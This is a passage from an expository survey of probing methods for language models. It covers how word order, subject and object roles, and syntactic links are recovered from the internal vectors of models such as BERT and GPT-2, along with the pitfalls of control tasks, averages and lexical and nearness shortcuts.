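Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) reply in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled models did learn something about word order. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the final vectors of two words in an ordinary sentence, which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the fully shuffled one, and 50.2% for a model without position vectors.

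This test alone shows only that the shuffled models pass on the positions they receive as input. The position vectors that these models learned are more informative. Vectors for nearby positions resemble each other in a regular way, which suggests that the models learned about distances between tokens.

Ravishankar and colleagues traced this partly to the fact that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The tokens of a word such as "linguistics" therefore stayed together in their normal order, and the model could learn that adjacent tokens matter. Words in short sentences also keep some of their original neighbours by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the tokens instead of whole words, some regularity remained, because certain words are more common in short sentences and so give clues about where a sentence ends. This regularity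 disappeared when they shuffled tokens across the entire corpus.

The shuffled models aren't a clean baseline without word order, and their good probe scores may be partly due to the order that remained. Even so, those scores gave little indication that the models had not learned enough to make verbs agree reliably with their subjects.

### Counting the examples a probe needs

Zhang and Bowman's 1% test shows that two sets of vectors can support similar accuracy in the end while differing greatly in how many examples the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put this effort into the score itself. They measure how many bits it takes to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One way to do this is to send the labels in blocks and retrain the probe after each one:

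description length = bits for block 1 without a probe + bits for block 2 with a probe trained on block 1 + bits for block 3 with a probe trained on blocks 1 and 2 + …

A label costs −log₂ of the probability that the current probe gave it, the same penalty as in usable information.

Suppose we have 1,000 subjects and objects to label. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, because there is no probe yet. At layer A, the next 300 take 0.3 bits each and the last 600 take 0.1, for a total of 100 + 90 + 60 = 250 bits. At layer B, the probe learns more slowly, so the middle 300 labels take 0.9 bits each and the total is 100 + 270 + 60 = 430 bits. An ordinary probing study would report the same final performance for both layers, but the description lengths show that the role is much easier to learn from layer A.

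Voita and Titov found comparisons based on description length more informative and more stable than those from ordinary probes. Description length also penalises memorising, since a probe can't predict a word's random label before it has seen that label. Hewitt and colleagues note that usable information doesn't account for the number of examples, so the two measures complement each other. They also note that description length still depends on the choice of probe.

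However, a probe can learn from few examples even when the layer it reads doesn't use context. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to predict dependency labels and found that BERT's layer 0, which has no context, gave better results than layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples. With more examples, layer 6 did better. Probes on layer 0 were faster to learn the simplest relations, such as the link between "the" and its noun. A description length measured on a small dataset could therefore favour layer 0.

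Comparing probes trained on small samples can also mislead for reasons unrelated to language. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of ELMo's word embeddings by joining each one to a copy of itself, probes trained on them learned faster and overtook probes trained on ELMo's first contextual layer, on samples of up to about 2,000 examples. The copy added no information, and with all the data it made almost no difference.

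### Predicting the vector from the property

All these methods predict a property from a vector. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe takes a list of properties for each token and predicts the model's vector with a regularised linear regression. The researchers then remove one group of properties, fit the regression again and measure how much worse the prediction gets:

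unexplained variance = squared prediction error ÷ total squared variation of the vectors

contribution of syntax = unexplained variance without syntax − unexplained variance with all properties

In their experiment on BERT, Shen and colleagues represented each word's lexical properties with a 100-dimensional fastText embedding. The syntactic properties included part of speech, dependency label, depth in the tree and the word's position in the sentence. Removing either group made the prediction worse at every layer, and removing the lexical group always had the larger effect. They conclude that syntax contributes something to BERT's vectors that lexical information doesn't explain.

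The encoding probe measures how much of the vector a property accounts for, which probe accuracy can't show. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, for example, an ordinary probe could recognise speech sounds from the top layers with accuracy well above baseline, but the sounds accounted for almost none of the variation in those layers. Nearly all of it came from differences between speakers.

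The comparison between lexical and syntactic contributions is less secure, because a group with more numbers can explain more variation regardless of what they represent. When Shen and colleagues reduced the lexical group to 25 numbers in a speech model, its contribution fell to about 57% of the original. They advise caution about such rankings.

The syntactic contribution may also not be purely structural. A linear classifier recovered only 63% of part-of-speech tags from the fastText embeddings, whereas Zhang and Bowman got about 90% on their corpus from word types alone. The lexical group therefore probably misses much lexical information, some of which a part-of-speech label could supply. The experiment also counts position as syntax, although BERT receives it as part of its input.

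### Which explanations each control rules out

The table assumes that the probe or model does clearly better than its comparison.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Word-only baseline | The score comes from each word's most common label | Similarity to known words, position, neighbouring words |
| Control task | The probe has memorised a separate label for each word | Regular lexical patterns, such as people being subjects |
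| Conditional probing | The probe could have got the same result from the word's embedding | Neighbouring words, and position if the embedding omits it |
| Sentences with the word-only baseline at chance | The probed word itself gives the answer away | Features copied from a fixed place in the sentence |
| Untrained network | The architecture mixes in enough context without training | Training preserves neighbouring words in a more convenient form |
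| Model trained on shuffled text | Knowing which words occur together is enough | Familiarity with short sequences of words |
| Description length | The probe succeeds only because it has a great many examples | Lexical patterns that are quick to learn |
| Encoding probe | The syntactic properties merely duplicate the lexical ones in the regression | Lexical information missing from the regression, position |

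## Subjects and objects in unexpected roles

In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested their probes separately on nouns such as "onion" in "The onion chopped the chef" to find out at which layers the lexical shortcut stops mattering. These experiments built on a 2021 study of many languages.

### Subjects in 24 languages

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) probed a multilingual BERT in 24 languages. For each language and layer, they trained an MLP probe with 64 hidden units to distinguish 1,012 subjects of transitive verbs from 1,012 objects. They left out pronouns and the subjects of passive verbs. Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10, where it passed 90% in most languages.

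They then tested the probes on a kind of noun absent from training, the subject of a verb with no object, as in "The chef laughed". English uses the same form for this subject as for the subject of a verb with an object, as in "she laughed" and "she chopped it". Basque is an ergative language, which means the person who laughs gets the same case marking as the thing someone chops. Hindi and Urdu follow this pattern only in some constructions.

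In most languages, the probes labelled these nouns as subjects. The Basque, Hindi and Urdu probes labelled more of them as objects, though not consistently, and still leaned towards "object" when the researchers tested them on the other languages. Case endings could explain the results within each language, because a Basque noun before "laughed" has the same ending as the objects in the training data. But English nouns have no such endings, so the probes must have picked up something more general. With only three languages the evidence is thin, and the Finnish and Estonian probes also leaned towards "object" although neither language is ergative.

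At layer 10, probes trained on one language and tested on another averaged 82.6% accuracy. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that the model encodes subjects in parallel ways across languages. But a lexical pattern could also transfer. If words for people have similar vectors in every language, a probe that has learned "people are subjects" from Finnish will do fairly well in Hindi.

The study found signs of such a pattern. At layer 10, the probes gave living things a 16% higher probability of being subjects, after allowing for their actual role. The probes also did not clearly classify passive subjects, such as "onion" in "The onion was chopped by the chef", as subjects or objects. The researchers take this as evidence that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, mixing grammar with meaning, as some linguists have proposed for human language. *Where Animacy Lives in Large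 Language Models* (2026) cites behavioural studies in which people, too, more readily interpreted living things as the doers. But the probes could have failed to classify "onion" clearly just because onions are usually objects. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers needed nouns whose usual role differs from their role in the sentence.

### Splitting the nouns by what the word suggests

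The 2022 study used English because its word order determines grammatical role, and because there was enough annotated text to create and check unusual sentences. It trained the same kind of probe on ordinary sentences, with one probe for each layer of the smaller BERT and of GPT-2.

The extra probe, trained on the lookup-table entries without position, determined which role each word suggests:

expected role = subject if this probe gives "subject" a probability above 0.5, otherwise object

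A noun is prototypical if its actual role matches the expected one, and non-prototypical otherwise. The same word can be either. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald contrast "The man held the umbrella" with "The umbrella protected the man" in *When classifying arguments, BERT doesn't care about word order*, a shorter account of the same work. The split between prototypical and non-prototypical nouns applied only to the test nouns.

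Probes on BERT identified the roles of prototypical nouns well from layer 0 to layer 12. For non-prototypical nouns, their predictions tended towards the wrong role in the early layers, improved gradually over the first half of the network, and were accurate only after the middle layers.

Papadimitriou and colleagues show these results as curves of the average probability of "subject", without printing the values. This average isn't the same as accuracy. An average of 0.7 for a group of subjects could mean that the probe gave every noun 0.7 and classified them all correctly, or that it gave 70% of them a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and so got 30% wrong.

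### How an average hides the rare cases

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a test set has 900 prototypical and 100 non-prototypical nouns:

| Input to the probe | Prototypical, correct | Non-prototypical, correct | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90.0% |
| Layer 2 | 873 (97%) | 15 (15%) | 88.8% |
| Layer 6 | 873 (97%) | 55 (55%) | 92.8% |
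| Layer 10 | 873 (97%) | 90 (90%) | 96.3% |

At layer 2, an overall accuracy of 88.8% looks respectable, yet the probe gets 85 of the 100 non-prototypical nouns wrong. Between layers 2 and 10, accuracy on those nouns rises by 75 points, but the average rises by only 7.5:

rise in the average = share of non-prototypical nouns × rise in their accuracy = 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 points

This assumes that accuracy on the prototypical nouns stays the same. Someone who plotted only the average would probably conclude that BERT represents grammatical role almost as well at layer 2 as at layer 10. For the real data, Papadimitriou and colleagues say the average would show "a very moderate change" across layers.

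An average hides less when non-prototypical nouns are more common, and a tenth may be too low an estimate of their share. People identified the doer about 89% of the time in Mahowald and colleagues' experiment, but they had both nouns and the verb, while the word-embedding probe has only one noun. The same study also classified the nouns in 1,090 English clauses as living or lifeless. The subject was lifeless in 566 clauses, and the object was living in 136. A rule that labels living things as subjects and everything else as objects would get 702 of the 2,180 nouns wrong, or about a third. A probe should do better than this rule, because a word embedding contains more than this one distinction. But if non-prototypical nouns did make up a third, the 75-point gain would raise the average by about 24 points, which would be hard to miss.

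### A group defined by a probe's mistakes

The first row of the table is 100% and 0% by definition, because a noun counts as non-prototypical if the word-embedding probe gets it wrong. BERT's layer-0 vectors add little to the word embeddings except position, so failure on non-prototypical nouns there also follows largely from the definition. From layer 1 onwards, BERT's attention can use the rest of the sentence, so the continued failure until the middle of the network is a real finding, not a result of the definition.

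But some of the later improvement could happen without any context. The word-embedding probe can be wrong because a noun has an unusual role in the sentence, or because the probe gets the noun's usual role wrong, perhaps because the noun is rare. Suppose 40 of its 100 mistakes on 1,000 nouns are of the second kind, and another probe, also without context, gets 30 of those right. If the two probes are equally accurate overall, the second must make 30 new mistakes on the other 900 nouns. It would then score 30% on the 100 non-prototypical nouns and 96.7% on the other 900.

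The rise from 0% to 30% would be regression to the mean, the tendency of a group selected for poor results to do better when tested again. The rise could even look gradual, because word identity becomes harder to read with depth in BERT, so deeper probes may share fewer of the word-embedding probe's mistakes.

Regression to the mean can't explain a probe's success on nouns whose roles really are unusual. If "onion" is an object nine times out of ten, a probe given only the word can get the tenth case right by always answering "subject", but then it gets the other nine wrong. High accuracy on both kinds of sentence requires context. The experiment doesn't measure how many of the non-prototypical nouns really are in unusual roles and how many are words whose usual role was misjudged. A cleaner version would estimate each word's usual role from counts in separate text.

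The probes may have failed at early layers even where the vectors contained some information about word order. They were trained on ordinary sentences, in which the word usually suggests the right role, so training rewarded them for relying on the word rather than on a weaker signal about word order. A probe trained on equal numbers of prototypical and non-prototypical nouns might succeed at an earlier layer. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Kunz and Kuhlmann's results for unusual part-of-speech tags, the largest gain usually came at layer 1.

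### The same nouns in both roles

The swap experiment avoids the selection problem because Papadimitriou and colleagues did not select sentences for expected or unexpected roles. They searched the annotated text for verbs with a full noun as subject and another as object. The two nouns had to be both singular or both plural, and neither could belong to a compound or a full name. They then swapped the two nouns and tested the existing probes on both the original and swapped sentences.

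Each noun can then serve as its own comparison:

gap = average probability of "subject" when the nouns are subjects − average probability of "subject" when the same nouns are objects

A probe that detects only the word gives "onion" the same probability in both sentences, so its gap is zero however accurate it is. Regression to the mean can't create a gap, because nobody selected the nouns based on a probe's earlier mistakes. Information about which other words are in the sentence can't create one either, since both versions contain the same words.

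In BERT, the probabilities for the same nouns clearly diverged between the two versions, and in the higher layers the probes were highly accurate on both. This is the study's best evidence because it shows that changing only the word order changes a noun's vector, and that a probe trained on ordinary sentences correctly classifies the noun by its new role.

In a random sample of the swapped sentences used to test the probes, some no longer make sense. "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl", and a physics text now includes "a moving energy exchanges its kinetic body for potential energy". Others still make sense, such as "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy". A few are flawed, such as "When the inches become a few plants tall", which comes from a sentence about plants growing a few inches tall, where "inches" is a measurement and not really an object.

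The swap moves only the nouns, so each noun gets new neighbours. In "A hand raises her girl", "girl" now follows "her". A possessive like "her" often refers back to the subject, so it may often appear next to objects, and a probe could use it as a clue. Each noun also moves to the other side of the verb and to a different part of the sentence. The swap therefore shows that word order affects the vectors in a way that matters for role, but not which aspect of word order is responsible.

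### Rough position and exact order

The probes might have relied on whether a noun is near the beginning or the end of the sentence. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, which kept each word roughly where it had been. They then trained and tested new probes on the scrambled sentences. They left BERT unchanged, whereas other researchers have pretrained models on shuffled text.

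The new probes still did well on prototypical nouns at every layer, but they stayed close to chance on non-prototypical nouns, even in late layers. The researchers conclude that rough position isn't enough to override a word's usual role.

That conclusion seems right, but chance is a strange benchmark here, because a probe relying only on the word would get nearly all the non-prototypical nouns wrong rather than half. A result near 50% could mean that the remaining word order partly counteracted the word's influence, or it could be regression to the mean again. Such a result isn't evidence that scrambled sentences contain no information about role.

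Scrambling can also change word order more than the limit of "no more than two places" suggests. "The chef chopped the onion" can become "The chopped onion chef the", which reverses the two nouns and puts the verb before both. Nouns more than three places apart can't switch order, but a verb can still move to the other side of a nearby noun. BERT learned from normal text, so it may also process scrambled sentences badly in ways that have little to do with grammatical role.

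So the experiment makes rough position an unlikely explanation for the swap results, but the probes may still have relied on whether the nearest verb comes before or after the noun. Scrambling disrupts that cue as well as the structure of the clause.

### What GPT-2 has to go on

Papadimitriou and colleagues repeated all three experiments on GPT-2 and reported similar behaviour (figures in an appendix). The probabilities for the same words again diverged after swapping, and the probes stayed near chance on non-prototypical nouns in scrambled sentences.

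Similar curves may mean different things in the two models. Because GPT-2 works from left to right, its vector for "hand" in "A hand raises her girl" can't reflect "raises". A probe that correctly labels "hand" as a subject must rely on the noun's position and the words before it.

This can work well, because the probe only has to choose between the subject and the object of a transitive verb. An English object usually follows its verb, so a noun with no verb before it is very probably a subject. Later in a sentence, other words can help. In "It was known that a moving energy", a verb comes before the noun, but "that" suggests that a new clause has begun and that its subject comes next. Such clues should help GPT-2 predict the next word, since a verb is likely to follow a subject. The probe may therefore be detecting a prediction about the noun's role, made before the text has determined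 that role.

GPT-2's figure for the swapped sentences covers words that were originally objects and became subjects. Such a word usually comes after its verb in the original sentence and before it in the swapped one. A model could therefore produce different vectors for the word in the two sentences just by tracking whether a verb has already occurred, without representing who did what to whom. Nouns that changed from subject to object, such as "girl" in "A hand raises her girl", are a better test of what GPT-2 does with a complete clause.

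### Larger models and other languages

The 2022 experiments cover two small models, one language and a choice between two roles. They also don't test whether either model uses the role to predict words. In the slides for a later talk, *What can language models teach us about structure in human language?*, Papadimitriou (2025) asks whether subjecthood in language models depends on prototypes or on a discrete syntactic process, and answers "both". The two studies support that answer for BERT, but the evidence for larger models is less direct.

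*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) comes closest. It tested five models, the largest being MPT with 30 billion weights. The test sentences came in pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Linear probes at each layer used a single vector summarising the sentence to predict whether it was plausible. The two sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a probe can't distinguish them without some information about word order.

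When one noun was a living thing and the other wasn't, the probes did as well in the late layers as probes trained on people's plausibility ratings, and in some models they already did so in the middle layers. When both were people, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", accuracy generally rose above chance at a later layer and mostly stayed below that of the probes trained on ratings. In MPT, accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the late ones.

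These results suggest that word-order information becomes easier to read with depth in larger models too. But the probes predicted plausibility, not grammatical role, and a probe might label "The laptop bought the teacher" implausible because "laptop bought" is an odd word sequence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) also reverses roles, but it measures the similarity of whole sentences.

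Two studies from 2026 probe for roles more directly, but neither separates expected roles from unexpected ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object of a sentence from its embedding in three models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The subjects and objects were drawn from 77 nouns. Every probe was nearly perfect except the one for objects in ModernBERT, a newer model of the BERT type. A single score for each role could hide a weakness on rare cases, as in the invented example, although near-perfect scores leave little room for one.

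*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* trained small left-to-right models from scratch and had them answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by picking out words in a sentence. With their transformer layers frozen, the trained models scored 12 to 19 points higher than untrained ones. The paper argues that attention must contribute, because the lookup table gives "dog" the same vector in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". The argument holds for this pair, but in ordinary text the meanings of the words are often enough to tell who did what. Testing the models on sentences with the subject and object swapped would show how much they rely on those meanings.

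A later result on Hindi complicates the 2021 study. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences in Basque, Hindi and Swahili. In Hindi, an ergative marker on the subject requires the perfective form of the verb. All the models handled this well except multilingual BERT, whose vectors had seemed to reflect Hindi's ergative pattern. Even if a probe can detect a trace of the pattern in the vectors, the model doesn't apply it reliably when choosing a verb form.

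## Nonsense words, reversible events and nested clauses

A probe that labels "hand" as the subject of "A hand raises her girl" has overridden the noun's usual role. But "hand" is still a familiar word and is right next to its verb. Other researchers have replaced familiar words with made-up ones, used pairs of nouns equally likely to be the doer, or put other words between a subject and its verb.

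### Sentences of made-up words

"The florb glinches the spand" means nothing, but "glinches" is clearly the verb and "florb" its subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used sentences like this to test whether probes for dependency trees rely on what the words mean. They took 1,398 sentences of annotated web text and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords wherever they had one with the right grammatical form, such as a plural noun for a plural noun. They kept the dependency trees and words such as "the" and "by" unchanged. A probe that relies only on sentence structure should score equally well on both versions.

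They trained two kinds of probe, Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences. Both compute distances between words in the same way, but the perceptron probe is trained to find the right links instead of the exact distances. For the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, they used whichever layer worked best on a separate set of sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect changes with depth.

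With the perceptron probe, made-up words lowered UUAS (the share of correct links) by 15.4 points on average. All three models still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fixed word vectors combined with position.

The structural probe's results look worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances, which is 1 if the probe ranks all the pairs of words correctly. One baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence a typical tree for its length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, though its score fell by only 0.041. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

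So the probes had relied partly on the words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the drop may reflect a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on made-up words, but the researchers didn't have enough such words.

The models probably split most pseudowords into pieces, and the researchers represented each split word by the vector of its first piece. In BERT, that vector can include information from the later pieces, but in GPT-2 it can't. If GPT-2's first piece of "glinches" is "glin", the probe gets a vector with no information about the ending that marks the word as a verb. This may also have contributed to GPT-2's poor results, although the experiment didn't test this.

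Some of the effect probably comes from the models themselves. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' behaviour without a probe. The models did better with grammars based on phrases than with those based on word positions. This advantage shrank with nonsense words but remained in every model.

Another option is to use real words in implausible sentences. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) used sentences such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate" to test for structural priming, in which one sentence makes a model more likely to predict another with the same structure. The results suggest that the model's encoding of structure depends at least partly on plausibility.

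Trees without labels also leave out much of syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with just over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels. These trees don't show which noun is the subject, so testing who did what to whom requires a different experiment.

### Who saved whom

A lawyer can save an author as easily as an author can save a lawyer, so the nouns in "The lawyer saved the author" don't give away the doer. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* used 94 sentences of this kind. The researchers compared each one with its passive and its reversal:

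| Sentence | Subject | Doer |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author (original) | lawyer | lawyer |
| The author was saved by the lawyer (passive) | author | lawyer |
| The author saved the lawyer (reversal) | author | author |

The passive means almost the same as the original sentence, while the reversal keeps the original's structure but swaps who acts on whom. If a model's vectors mainly reflected who did what to whom, the passive should be closer to the original than the reversal is.

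The researchers tested BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an 8-billion-parameter model. They represented each sentence by a single vector, taken from a special token at the start in BERT and from the final full stop in the others. They put the vectors' entries on a common scale, then measured the cosine similarity between vectors.

In all four models, the reversal was closer to the original than the passive was. This pattern held across layers, though the detailed results are for the last layer. Shared words also mattered, since both the passive and the reversal were closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the meaning and structure but changes the words.

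People judged the sentences quite differently. When 120 participants rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100, they rated the passive as much closer to the original than the reversal. They rated the reversal no closer than "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which changes the words, the structure and the roles.

This comparison shows which information dominates the vectors, but it can't show that information about roles is missing. People can ignore the wording when they judge whether two sentences are similar, whereas cosine similarity is computed from every entry in the vectors, and most entries may have nothing to do with roles.

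### Looking for roles in part of the vector

The second experiment therefore tested for role information in any part of the vector. It used 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 structures ranging from a plain active sentence, in which a man gives a woman some milk, to passives and sentences that open with "It was the milk that". Each structure also had a version in which the woman was the giver. With only simple actives and passives, a classifier could have relied on the order of the nouns and the presence of the word "by". These cues are much less useful across 12 structures.

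The researchers trained a linear classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two. Its input was the difference between two sentences' vectors, and it classified the roles as the same or reversed. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and most results were below 60%. The best result, from GPT-2's layer 5, was only slightly higher on average, and it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were in the test.

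These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier had to tell from the difference between two sentences' vectors whether the giver was the same. Suppose one entry of the vector is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference in that entry is 0 if the giver is the same, and +2 or −2 if the giver changes, depending on which sentence comes first. If both orders occur, no linear classifier can separate 0 from +2 and −2, because 0 lies between them. So the classifier could fail even if a linear probe could identify the giver in each sentence every time.

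The researchers also gave a classifier the attention weights between the main words of each sentence, but only for BERT, because in the other models a word can't attend to later ones. Several attention heads did well, and the best, in layer 11, reached 79%, with little difference between pairs of similar and dissimilar structures. In this head, the attention weight from the verb to the doer was higher than to the receiver in most structures, whether or not the doer was the subject. For comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

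At least some heads in BERT evidently compute something that tracks the doer. But each head's output is only one of many contributions to a token's vector, so roles can guide attention without much affecting the similarity between whole sentences.

### Why a probe can succeed when similarity fails

In Papadimitriou and colleagues' swap experiment, probes on BERT's higher layers were highly accurate on nouns that had changed places. This doesn't contradict the similarity results, because the two studies measured different things.

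Part of the explanation is that the subject of a sentence is not always the doer. The lawyer is the doer in both the original and the passive, but the author is the subject in both the passive and the reversal. If a vector perfectly encoded which noun is the subject, but not which is the doer, the passive and the reversal would differ from the original in the same way, and the passive would also differ by the words "was" and "by". The reversal would then be closer to the original, as it was in all four models, even though a probe for subjects would make no mistakes.

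A probe can also pick out one direction in the vector, while cosine similarity adds up all of them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a way in which a vector could store roles. A plain sum of word vectors loses the word order, but the order survives if each word is first combined with a vector for its role:

sentence vector = cats ⊗ subject + chase ⊗ verb + dogs ⊗ object

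The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. McCoy and colleagues found that sums of this form, after a further linear transformation, closely approximate the vectors in seven language models.

We can use the untransformed sum to work out how much a reversal would change the similarity. Suppose every word vector and role vector has length 1, the three word vectors are at right angles to each other, and the vectors for "subject" and "object" have a cosine similarity of c. Then:

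similarity of a sentence and its reversal = (1 + 2c) ÷ 3

The similarity is 0.33 if the two role vectors are at right angles (c = 0) and rises to 0.93 if they are alike (c = 0.9). Even then, the two sentences differ in a definite direction, so a linear probe trained on these words could tell them apart perfectly.

That direction depends on the nouns, though. In this scheme, "doctor treats nurse" and "nurse treats doctor" differ by a combination of (doctor − nurse) and (subject − object), so there is no reason to expect a probe trained to detect that difference to work for "driver" and "passenger". Decoding the role from a single noun's vector is easier, because that vector could store "subject" or "object" without recording which noun has which role.

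In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. They probed Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, three-quarters of the way up the layers, for whether a noun was the doer or the person affected. The nouns came in three pairs: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. Each noun appeared in both roles, early and late in the sentence, and in several structures, including active and passive.

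| Vector | Nouns in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the sentence | Same pairs as in training | 97.5–98.9% |
| Last token of the sentence | A new pair | 28% |
| The noun itself | A new pair | 59–64% |

So in these models, a single vector for the whole sentence can contain who did what to whom, and a linear probe can easily recover it. The similarity study used the same kind of vector but different models, so this result doesn't prove that Llama 2 or GPT-2 stores roles as clearly.

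The results for new nouns fit the role-and-word scheme only in part. Under that scheme, a probe on the last token should do about as well as guessing, but 28% is far worse, so its answers were systematically reversed. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up. The probe on the noun's own vector did better, as expected, but 59–64% is still modest. With only two pairs of nouns to learn from, the probe may have learned features specific to those nouns. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained on 1,728 nouns from ordinary text, so their probe was much more likely to find a general pattern.

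Models' word predictions also depend to some extent on roles. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, found that models distinguish verbs that fit the roles of the preceding nouns from verbs that don't, but not in the same selective way as people do.

### Nearby words look connected

Nearness between words, like word identity, can help a probe without any sentence structure. Words that are linked in a tree are often neighbours, so a probe can get many links right just by joining words that are close together. This works even for made-up words.

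Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly nearness affects probes. They trained structural probes on ordinary web text, along with polar probes, which also predict each link's direction and label. Then they tested both on 80,000 generated sentences, looking at the link between a subject and its verb. These are the main types:

| Type of sentence | Example | Result for subject–verb links |
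|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | A distance of three words lowers accuracy by about 40 percentage points |
| Noun phrase before the verb | The mouse by the cat moves | The probe often links both nouns to the verb |
| Clauses inside clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Inner links do better than outer ones |
| Clauses one after another | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Accuracy falls with depth in the tree, then partly recovers |

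The adverbs are the clearest test of nearness, because they move the verb away from its subject without adding another noun. The nested clauses compare the effect of nearness with that of depth in the syntax tree. "Fox" and "protects" are deepest in the tree but next to each other, while "mouse" and "moves" are at the top but far apart. The link between "fox" and "protects" was easier for the probe, so nearness mattered more than depth in the tree.

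Nesting depth also seems to matter. When Diego-Simón and colleagues looked only at the innermost subject and verb, which are always adjacent, accuracy fell as they added clauses around the pair. But each extra clause also adds a noun and lengthens the sentence, so this test can't isolate the effect of depth. The trained probes did no better here than plain distances between the model's vectors.

A noun between a subject and its verb can cause a probe to link both nouns to the verb. The correct tree for "The mouse by the cat moves" has five links, including one between "mouse" and "moves" and one between "mouse" and "cat". If the probe links both nouns to "moves", it has to drop the link between "mouse" and "cat", since a tree can't contain a loop. It may still get the other four links right and score 80%, although its tree places "cat" as close to "moves" as "mouse" is.

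When a sentence contained one such phrase, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It made more mistakes when both nouns were singular or both were plural. When only one is plural, as in "The mice by the cat move", the verb's form matches only one of them, which seems to help. The probe therefore relies on more than how close the words are. It also made more errors when the verb disagreed with its subject, as people do. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT.

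One likely cause is that most links in the training text are short, and links between adjacent words are by far the most common. As with lexical shortcuts, training favors a probe that relies on a cue that is usually right. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode syntax in a way that a linear probe distorts, or may not fully encode it.

### Predictable words and familiar words

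Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probe accuracy hardly depended on how predictable a word was in its context. They suggest that probes should therefore be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deeply nested links. This is compatible with the large drop in accuracy on made-up words, because a word can be surprising without being unfamiliar. In "The cat chased the onion", "onion" is hard to predict, but the model has a well-trained vector for it that encodes, among other things, that it is a noun. The model has no comparable vector for a made-up word like "florb".

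The result doesn't rule out lexical shortcuts either. "Onion" is usually an object whether or not the sentence leads us to expect an onion, so a probe can use that fact in both cases.

A larger comparison found that nearness and word identity both matter for probe accuracy. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a structural probe recovered each of 42 kinds of link between words in newspaper text. In BERT, the average distance between the two words, the variation in that distance and the diversity of the head words together explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between kinds. (The head is the word that the other one attaches to, such as the verb for a subject.) Accuracy tended to be lower for kinds with longer distances and more diverse heads. The pattern also held in DeBERTa, ModernBERT, GPT-2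 and GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion weights.

Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect of diverse heads as a sign of limited abstraction, since an abstract representation of "subject" should work equally well for any verb. This is reasonable, but kinds of link differ in many ways besides distance and diversity, and it is hard to separate these influences with only 42 kinds.

Nearness alone doesn't explain how the probe finds every link. In "I think he needs cookies", the verb "needs" attaches to "think". Links of this kind span a very wide range of distances, but in BERT the probe's accuracy on them hardly fell as the distance grew. A probe that relied only on nearness would do much worse on the long links.

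### Nearness and the depth of the layer

Diego-Simón and colleagues probed only layer 16 of each model (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 and the larger BERT), so their study can't show whether the nearness shortcut weakens from early to late layers.

Vigneaux and colleagues probed layers throughout the models and found that BERT's deeper layers were better at recovering links between distant words. This fits Slobodkin and colleagues' finding that examples with longer contexts have a later expected layer. As Kunz and Kuhlmann suggested, a rise in accuracy across layers may therefore partly reflect information from further away in the sentence rather than a more abstract representation of syntax.

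The relative depth of the best-scoring layer also varies between models. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the structural probe did best at the eighth of 12 layers in BERT and GPT-2, but at the eighth of 28 in GPT-J.

### What each design holds constant

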